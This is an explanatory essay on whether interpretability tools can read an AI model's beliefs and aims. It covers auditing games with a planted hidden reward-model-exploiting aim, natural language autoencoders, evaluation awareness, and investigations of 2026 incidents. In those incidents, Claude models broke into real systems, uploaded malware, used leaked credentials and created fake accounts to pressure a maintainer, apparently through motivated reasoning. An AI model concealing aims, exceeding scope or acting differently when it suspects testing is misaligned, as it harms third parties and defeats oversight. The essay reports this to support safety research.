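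Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied when the same model settles on a move. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and made it choose immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, usually hundreds of words or word-pieces before a decision appeared in the text.

The earlier text did affect the model's choice of move. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model one position together with the beginning of its reasoning about another, it tended to choose the move that fit that reasoning. They also added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 70%, it always switched to the second. It still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its preference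 in fewer than 10% of cases.

Changing the activations was much less effective. Okcu and colleagues could use the activations for the last dozen pieces of text to predict quite well how settled the model was. But when they pushed these activations towards a particular move, the model made that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random push. Arghal and colleagues could affect the model's choices by replacing activations only if they did it in every layer at once. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), changing what a model seemed to believe about a game had only a weak effect on its actions.

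A failed intervention, like a failed search for an aim, tells us little if it was weak. Okcu and colleagues may have been editing the wrong thing, because knowing how settled the model is doesn't tell us which move it has settled on. Even when they replaced all the activations for those last pieces of text with activations from another decision, the model switched to the other decision's move in only 21% of cases. Most of what determined the move must have been elsewhere, perhaps in the activations for earlier parts of the text. Editing this model's written reasoning, which anyone can read, was the most effective way they found to change a move.

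## How reliable the tools for reading aims from activations are

To test a tool for reading aims, researchers need a network whose aim they already know, so that they can check the tool's results against it. They can train a network to have a certain aim, then see whether people who don't know the aim can find it with the tool.

### A model with a planted aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, planting an aim that involved reward models. These networks score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people like, but they have flaws that a chatbot can exploit to earn high scores. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to give whatever answers it believed reward models would score highly, even if those answers were worse for the user.

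*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this training worked. The model first learned from made-up documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was. Marks and colleagues kept the other five as a test. The finished model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

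Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, which described the biases in plain English, we can't tell how much they would have learned from the model's internals alone.

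Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained without the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that a sparse autoencoder may essentially be a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. Nobody will have such documents if an aim arises by accident.

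### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which describes activations in words. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model they want to study on some text and record its activations at one point in the text and one layer.
2. A second model, the verbaliser, receives these numbers in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages describing them.
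3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to work out the original numbers.
4. The researchers compare the two lists of numbers. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

Both helpers start as copies of the model under study. To measure how well they do, the researchers compare their error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

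score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve with training, presumably because a description that omits something important should be harder to turn back into the original activations. But the score doesn't directly reward the verbaliser for writing anything true, or even readable. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They admit that this request is leading. When an NLA describes a model as suspecting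 or planning something, that wording may come partly from what Opus imagined.

The two helpers might also have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that human readers can't see. To test this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well, so it was probably relying on the words' ordinary meaning.

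They also edited descriptions to change what a model wrote. Claude Opus 4.6, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, seems to plan to end its line about the starving rabbit with "rabbit". The researchers took the NLA's description of its activations at the line break and changed the rabbit to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activations. When they scaled up the difference enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and usually ended with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

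### Finding the planted aim again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an AI agent use NLAs to audit the model with the planted aim. The agent was built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game. In a typical successful run, it asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and looked at the NLA's descriptions, some of which connected the chocolate with known biases of reward models. Agents with an NLA could find the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

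The NLA had never been trained on the Oxford documents either, but its helper models began as copies of the model that had. This setup is legitimate because an auditor would use an NLA on a real model in the same way. Still, the verbaliser's output may have reflected what it had already learned about the study as well as what was in the activations.

The result is weaker evidence that the method can find an unknown aim, for two reasons. The agents knew that the model was misaligned, because their instructions asked for the root cause. The researchers also knew where to look. They trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. For their other main tests, they trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through. When they tried an NLA at that depth here, its output often mentioned particular biases but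 never connected them with reward models. Someone who used only that layer might have concluded that the model had some odd habits and no aim behind them.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. This is good evidence for the method, since NLAs led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without them.

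In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have been deceptive. The NLA's descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 in advance, and they mentioned deception only where the model was giving its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't been planning to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features affect the output, confirmed that the model had calculated 491 beforehand. The model's intention is less certain, because it could have had the right answer ready and still meant to hide the tool's mistake.

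NLAs may be most useful for finding out whether a model believes it is being tested. If it does, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of its aims. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but one NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

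Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied things that should make it more or less suspicious that it was being tested. They counted a conversation as showing suspicion if the NLA's description of at least one of 50 randomly chosen points in the response mentioned a test. On this measure, 4% of ordinary coding sessions showed suspicion, and in all of those the user was designing tests. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own text. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Pushing the activations towards a known signal for being tested raised it, and pushing them the other way lowered it.

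These results support using NLAs to compare how suspicious a model is across situations, but not to measure how suspicious it is in any one of them. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, and the rate would probably have been higher if the researchers had sampled 500 points instead of 50.

### Inventing details

NLAs often describe things that aren't in the text. When Opus 4.6 was processing a passage about Korean historical records, its NLA named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the NLAs' statements and found that broad claims, such as a passage being about the Joseon dynasty, were true more often than names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several nearby points in the text were also more reliable.

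One reason the verbaliser invents details may be that false ones can carry very little penalty. If a description already conveys that the text is about Korean history, naming the wrong chronicle may hardly affect the rebuilt numbers. Deleting a single true statement worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not solve the problem.

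The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it can add plausible details that the activations don't contain. If the activations suggest an exam question, for example, it may add that someone is testing the model, because the two often occur together. We can check a description of a passage by reading the passage, but we can't check a description of the model's aims that way, and the error rates for passages may not apply to aims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for repeated themes and then testing them by other methods.

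### When nothing turns up

In the blackmail test, the NLA also missed suspicion that the model had stated outright. The model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested, and it did this more often than the NLA detected suspicion. The researchers had sampled only 50 points from responses thousands of word-pieces long, but even the activations right next to the model's statement often produced descriptions with no sign of suspicion.

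Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). By Bayes' rule, a failed search is weak evidence against misalignment unless the search would probably have found misalignment if it were there. One way to measure that probability is to plant aims in models and test whether the search finds them.

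Planted aims may also be unusually easy to find. The model in the auditing game had learned descriptions of the biases it exploited from documents used in its training. A model might have learned no such description of an aim that emerged by accident. It may also be unable to describe some of its tendencies, such as what triggers a hidden behaviour, even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations.

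Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining, a method that doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including some with secret triggers. But it requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour, so it wouldn't help find an aim that was there from the start.

### Probes and the word "not"

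Some of the difficulties appear even with simple statements of fact. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to detect from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on statements with "not" added. If a probe has found what the model believes, its answer should reverse when we change "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is not the capital of France". But probes trained on statements without "not" often did worse than chance on statements with it. They may have partly learned to detect associated words, such as "Paris" and "France", which appear in both sentences.

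Levinstein and Herrmann also examined a method that doesn't need statements labeled true or false. It looks for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. But other properties follow the same pattern. If most people believe a statement, they generally don't believe its negation, so the method might find what is commonly believed instead of what the model believes.

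In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues found a partial explanation for why truth probes can fail on sentences containing "not". Models' activations seem to contain one signal for truth and another that matches it in sentences without "not" but reverses when a sentence is negated. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can therefore rely on the wrong signal. Training on both kinds of sentence largely solves this problem. The result is encouraging, but researchers could fix the probe only because someone had thought to test it on negations. A probe for deception or ambition could have a similar flaw that nobody has thought to test for.

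### Several explanations of one network

Even if researchers go beyond probes and work out a complete explanation of how a network produces its output, it may not be the only one. In another paper from 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks, such as reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and searched exhaustively for explanations. Many parts of the same network could each reproduce its output perfectly, and each part allowed several interpretations. When the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found matches for several incompatible algorithms.

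For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation is faithful only if it gives the right output and its steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This rules out many explanations, but how many depends on what counts as a match. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, we can match practically any network with any algorithm if we may translate the network's activations into the algorithm's steps in any way we like.

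A small example shows how this can happen. Imagine a network that controls a mouse. There is cheese on the left or right, and there is also a cat on the left or right. Before moving, the network computes one number:

| Cheese | Cat | Number | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 12 | Left |
| Left | Right | 31 | Left |
| Right | Left | 47 | Right |
| Right | Right | 80 | Right |

The network goes left if the number is below 40 and right otherwise. It always goes to the cheese, and the cat makes no difference.

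Now suppose someone claims that the network steers by the cat. On this account, it first computes whether the cheese and the cat are on the same side, then heads towards the cat if they are and away from it if they aren't. This gives the right move in all four cases. We can also "find" these steps in the network by reading 12 as "same side, cat on the left", 47 as "different sides, cat on the left", and so on.

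The theory even passes an intervention test. If we start with 12 and change "same side" to "different sides" while leaving the cat on the left, our translation table has us replace 12 with 47. The theory predicts that the mouse will now run right, away from the cat, and it does. Every other swap works too. But the swaps work because we wrote a translation table that makes the theory come out right, so they don't show that the network represents cats.

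One solution is to allow only simple translations. We can read the cheese's position from the number with a single cut-off at 40, whereas the cat's position needs three cut-offs. This favours the view that the number represents the cheese's position, but only if networks generally store the information they use in simple ways. Sutter and colleagues regard this as a dilemma, because simple translations might miss what a network is doing, and very flexible ones can find things that aren't there. With flexible translations, they could perfectly match an algorithm for a language task to models with random weights that couldn't do the task.

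This is a problem for NLAs, which use an entire language model as the translator. Rebuilding the activations doesn't solve it, because "same side, cat on the left" identifies the number 12 just as well as "cheese on the left, cat on the left". Testing new situations could help. If we add a dog or put the cheese in the middle, the table has no entry for the new number, and someone who believes the cat theory has to predict the result before seeing it.

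Uncertainty about how a network pursues its aim is different from uncertainty about what that aim is. Two explanations of the mouse network might differ on how it locates the cheese but include the same aim, finding the cheese. The uncertainty matters more when the explanations differ on the aim itself.

### Believing, wanting and considering

Even if we could translate activations perfectly, we might learn only which concepts a network was using. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so we need to know how its concepts combine. We also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents. A system that represents an earthquake happening might expect one, be trying to cause one, or be supposing one for the sake of argument.

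Chalmers's thought log would record these attitudes as well as the concepts. It couldn't list them all, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes endless variations, such as that it is raining or Paris is in Peru. Chalmers suggests recording only active thoughts or the most important ones. A better version would add *reason logging*, which would record the earlier thoughts that led to each new one. For example, the log might show that a system decided to move its queen because it had the goal of winning a chess game and judged that the move would win.

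Existing methods provide parts of such a log. One team changed the weights of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model advised people who wanted to see it to fly to Rome. But when asked about towers in Rome, it didn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so this was at best a fragile belief. Another team trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read which squares had black or white pieces. When they changed the activations for one square, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers counts this as a stronger case, because the network used the information as a belief about the board. A third method finds which name goes with which country in a model's activations, so it can read, for example, that Greg lives in Italy.

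These methods all deal with something like belief, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to aims. We can train a probe to detect a black piece on a given square by using boards with and without one there, since we can look at each board to check. To train a probe for an aim, we would need systems that we already know do and don't have it. One way to get them is to plant the aim ourselves, but a probe trained on planted aims may not detect natural ones.

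Sparse autoencoders and the J-lens mainly find concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have improved the J-lens by sorting activations into groups and mostly discarding the groups that give poor readings. The new version is better at finding the intermediate results of a model's reasoning. If a model has to work out which country a city is in before naming the currency, such a tool might show the country, but it would not show whether the model has any aim involving that country. Features can also mislead us. A feature that is active whenever a model flatters someone may mark a habit rather than a thought about flattery or an intention to flatter.

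NLAs come closer to a thought log because they write sentences, which can express beliefs and aims as well as concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers then changed the reward to a penalty in the descriptions and pushed the model's activations in the direction that matched the edit. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and pushes in random directions had less effect.

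The edit seems to have changed a belief about which numbers earn a reward. The result is also some evidence about what the model wanted, because changing its belief about rewards shouldn't have changed its answer if it didn't care about them. But the model may have wanted the reward itself, or it may have treated the reward as a hint about what the people in charge wanted. The experiment is also delicate, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's choices and the researchers could not reproduce the effect on the public version of the model.

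The benchmark with the planted aim also tested what the model knew more directly than what it wanted. An auditor won by showing that the model knew its odd behaviour matched known biases of reward models. But a model could know this and still behave that way out of habit, rather than to get high scores. Its behaviour on the five biases held back from training is better evidence that it wanted high scores.

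Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb's 2025 paper *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* uses "reason" in another sense. Their method calculates how strongly each neuron's activity supports a proposition, such as that a picture shows the digit 2. This can help explain a network's output, but the activity is a reason in the sense that smoke is a reason to think there is a fire. A neuron's activity may support the answer "2" without the network having a motivating reason to give it.

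### Changing priorities

Many researchers have become less ambitious. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start from practical safety problems and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations, but found it hard to say what a given improvement was good for. They also tested whether probes built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly didn't. They still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things they hadn't thought to look for.

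Their main example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. When researchers weakened its internal signal for being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They discovered that the original result was misleading without needing a full explanation of the network.

According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. One reader of the announcement objected to the change of direction, arguing that major discoveries often come from curiosity and that Darwin could hardly have predicted how the theory of evolution would change the world. Another answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda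 and his colleagues say they can't rule out that the more ambitious approach will succeed, so their change of direction is weak evidence that networks are permanently opaque.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey said in a statement on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that as models become more capable, they may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

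This makes tools for reading activations more important, whether or not they are ready. It also limits the method that worked best on the maze-playing agent, because we can't edit reasons the model doesn't write down.

### What it would take to find no aim

To show convincingly that a network lacks an aim, researchers would need to specify the aim. "We found no hidden goals" is too vague, since a search for one aim can easily miss another. The researchers would also need to show that their method usually finds that specific aim in similar networks that have it, including some that acquired it without being trained on a description of it. They would need to test the method on networks without the aim as well, to measure how often it gives false alarms.

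A few successes don't show that a method is reliable. If a method finds the aim in all of 20 independently trained networks, we can be 95% confident only that its detection rate is at least about 86%, because a method with that rate would succeed on all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, if we started with even odds that a network had the aim and the method never raised false alarms, a failed search would still leave a 12% chance that the network had it. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95%, the method would have to succeed on 59 independently trained networks in a row. Successful audits of one network by 59 different auditors would not show this, because they could all depend on the same peculiarity of that network.

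The researchers would also have to search at the right time and in the right places. An aim may leave no trace in the activations while a model is writing a recipe, and appear only when the model has a chance to pursue it. So the search should cover situations in which the aim would change what the model does, including some that the model takes to be real, and the researchers should watch how the model behaves in them. The search should also cover enough layers and points in the text to catch a signal like the one in the auditing game. If the model acts as though it has the aim but the tool finds no sign of it in the activations, the tool may have missed it.

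## Incident investigations that had to say what a model believed and wanted

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to explain why their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. Whether the break-ins were honest mistakes or something worse seemed to depend on what the models had believed and wanted. Unlike in the auditing game, nobody had deliberately built the answer into the models beforehand.

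### An explanation that lasted six weeks

Developers often test how well a model can hack by having it play "capture the flag", an exercise in which it has to find a secret piece of text on a made-up company's computers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open. Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation, and it judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models.

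Anthropic had inferred this belief from the models' chain of thought, which regularly called the internet a simulation. It withdrew the explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), admitting that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had found a fourth incident, and had searched about 481 million transcripts of what models wrote and did without finding any others as serious. It now thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. It also thought the models had been reckless, because they kept working on their tasks even when this could do harm.

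### Four ways to investigate a belief

Anthropic began by reading the chain of thought, which shows the reasons a model gave at the time, but models don't write down everything that affects what they do. The investigators also cut transcripts off at various points and asked the model a question such as "Are you connected to the real internet?" The answers depended on the wording, and a vague "What's going on?" often got a different reply. Both methods rely on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, which was in doubt.

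*Resampling* doesn't need that assumption. Investigators take a transcript up to a certain action, edit something in it, such as a piece of evidence, and have the model continue it many times. If the edit changes how often the model attacks, the model's choice depends on what they edited. But the edited transcript may look unnatural, and in longer continuations another model has to make up the replies of the computers under attack. The model also starts with a record full of its earlier harmful actions, so it may just be continuing in the same way.

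Anthropic used two interpretability tools. Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions that can include invented details. The "template lens" measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word, and gives only scores for single words.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since the July explanation was wrong because it relied on the chain of thought. The most informative results came from comparing what the model did under different conditions. These comparisons are also safer because AI graders classified most of the outputs, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects a single percentage more than it affects the difference between two.

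### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public collection from which people install programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that were checking new uploads. One of them leaked a login, which the model used to enter that company's database.

Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of a real system in its reasoning for only three actions, or about 1% of the total. For 72% of its actions it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it didn't address the question. So Mythos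 5 was able to recognise the evidence but mostly took it to be part of the simulation during the task.

Some of this difference is reasonable. The separate instances were answering a direct question, and they hadn't read the instructions saying there was no internet access. Those instructions gave the model a reason to discount realistic details, since a simulation could contain them too. But enough evidence should still have outweighed the instructions. If the model started out 99% sure that everything was simulated, and each sign it saw was only twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation, seven independent signs would multiply the odds that the internet was real by 128, making it more likely than not.

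The model's answers to questions also changed as the run went on. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, this had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the malicious software went online. Models on long tasks periodically replace their transcript with a summary, and after the second summary the figure rose again to about 40%. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the reply as a private note (27% of the time, compared with 13% normally).

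When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it retracted the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or cut back its plans in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% and called the earlier figure a lazy hedge. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The answers could both be honest if the model changed its mind between them, as people do, but all it had received in between was the investigators' question, which was no evidence that the target was fake.

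### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by having the model continue from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. With no edits, the model wrote in about 11% of continuations that the target might be real. When the investigators added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking security certificates, that share rose to 88%. But the model still went on to act outside the exercise about 45% of the time in both conditions.

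If the model went ahead half the time when it took the target to be simulated and never when it thought the target might be real, the added evidence should have cut how often it went ahead from about 45% to 6%. That rate hardly changed, so whatever the model expressed by writing "this might be real" had little influence on what it did.

The investigators then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With this line added, the model never continued with its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload the software instead.

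Two simple explanations of the attack don't fit these results well. If Mythos 5 had believed that everything was simulated and had cared about real harm, the earlier evidence should have made it more cautious. If it had known all along that the internet was real and hadn't cared about harm, the plain statement should have made no difference. Perhaps the model goes ahead as long as it can still describe its target as simulated. Or perhaps it was unsure and accepted a high risk of harm, stopping only when it was certain. As with the chess program that often loses its queen, the same behaviour may come from a mistaken belief or from giving something too little weight.

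The plain statement may also have worked more like an instruction than like evidence. In a related experiment, the investigators reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but it stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Someone who learns that a gun is loaded doesn't normally forget it three steps later. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity overrides what it read before, as a kind of momentum.

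### Readings of the activations

The interpretability tools gave hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. Its reasoning referred to the environment as simulated in 234 places. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text questioned the simulation. The template lens also found activity for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

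We can't say how much the 44 cases matter without knowing the autoencoder's false-alarm rate. In one of them, the model wrote about a simulated payment page, and the autoencoder's description was that a real checkout page had loaded. "Real" might mean that the page was connected to an actual bank, or only that it had loaded properly.

The autoencoder's descriptions also suggested rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. One description included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may just describe the text, because the model was arguing that its environment was simulated and would probably have carried on. It considers these results inconclusive by themselves, and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

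### Two models with different explanations

Another incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down partway through the exercise, and the model ended up on the public internet. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica of the entire internet. The model then attacked what it took to be other contestants' targets. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

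This may be weaker evidence than it seems that the model cared whether its target was real, because when Anthropic restarted the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 200 actions about two-thirds of the time. But if whatever kept it going in one block also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

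What the model wrote about its surroundings still had a large effect on its behavior. It always backed off when the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. The July explanation therefore fits this model better than it fits Mythos 5, though the model's belief that the internet was simulated was poorly founded. Separate instances judged 66% of the evidence from its period of testing to be a sign of the real internet, whereas the model had judged 31% that way in its original reasoning. When asked about this bias, the model always admitted at least some of it.

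Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its exercise had a fictional target, but it found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised that the company was real but took it to be part of the exercise, and went on to download and alter the company's data. When the investigators added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate at which the model engaged with the company's system fell only from 69% to 67%. When they added a notice that the system was off limits, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was just reading. A more forceful note from the user reduced the rate to zero.

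Opus 4.7's actions therefore depended on signs that it had permission rather than signs that the situation was real, which is what we would expect if it attacked because it thought it was allowed to. We can't be sure that the notice changed a belief, because the model may simply obey notices. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. It seems never to have thought very hard about the matter, since it questioned its authorisation only 1.5% of the time in replays of the key moments.

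So the words "this is simulated" can appear in a transcript even when the model's behaviour mostly doesn't depend on that thought. Anthropic could tell, at least roughly, when it did, even though most of what happened inside the models remained opaque.

### The UK inquiry

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July, during tests in which it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI says no harm resulted.

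AISI said in August that it didn't yet know to what extent the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario" (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). It published its answer in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that the model would continue from. They made up to 16 changes, each suggesting or stating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Once they had made about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every sample, even with all 16 changes. When they also added a section headed "do not attack", it stopped in 22 of 25 samples.

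These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement always stopped the original plan. The statement's placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had received, whereas AISI made its changes in a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps. Anthropic had found that its own reminder quickly lost its effect.

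Six of the seven models that AISI compared frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, which was the correct year. Sometimes it reasoned that a proper exercise would never permit an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. This reasoning is circular because it assumes the attack was part of the exercise.

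The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite view. Less capable Claude models also made fewer of these mistakes, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. Yet an AI grader judged that the new evidence counted against any link with the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engages in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that would make it acceptable to finish the task.

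Motivated reasoning doesn't imply lying. A father who explains away every sign that his son is stealing may sincerely believe the boy is innocent. So even if this diagnosis is right, it leaves open whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote.

### Why newer models behaved better

AISI's broader test put models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

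Anthropic has some direct evidence that better training can reduce biased reasoning. It gave an unfinished version of Mythos 5 extra training on tasks such as impossible exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left such tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

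Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer Claude models were also much better at recognising AISI's exercises as tests of their behaviour. Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested in only 2% of its runs. AISI can't tell how much of the improvement comes from awareness of being tested, and doesn't claim that all of it does. Knowing that Anthropic gave the model extra training doesn't settle this, because the training might also have made the model better at noticing tests.

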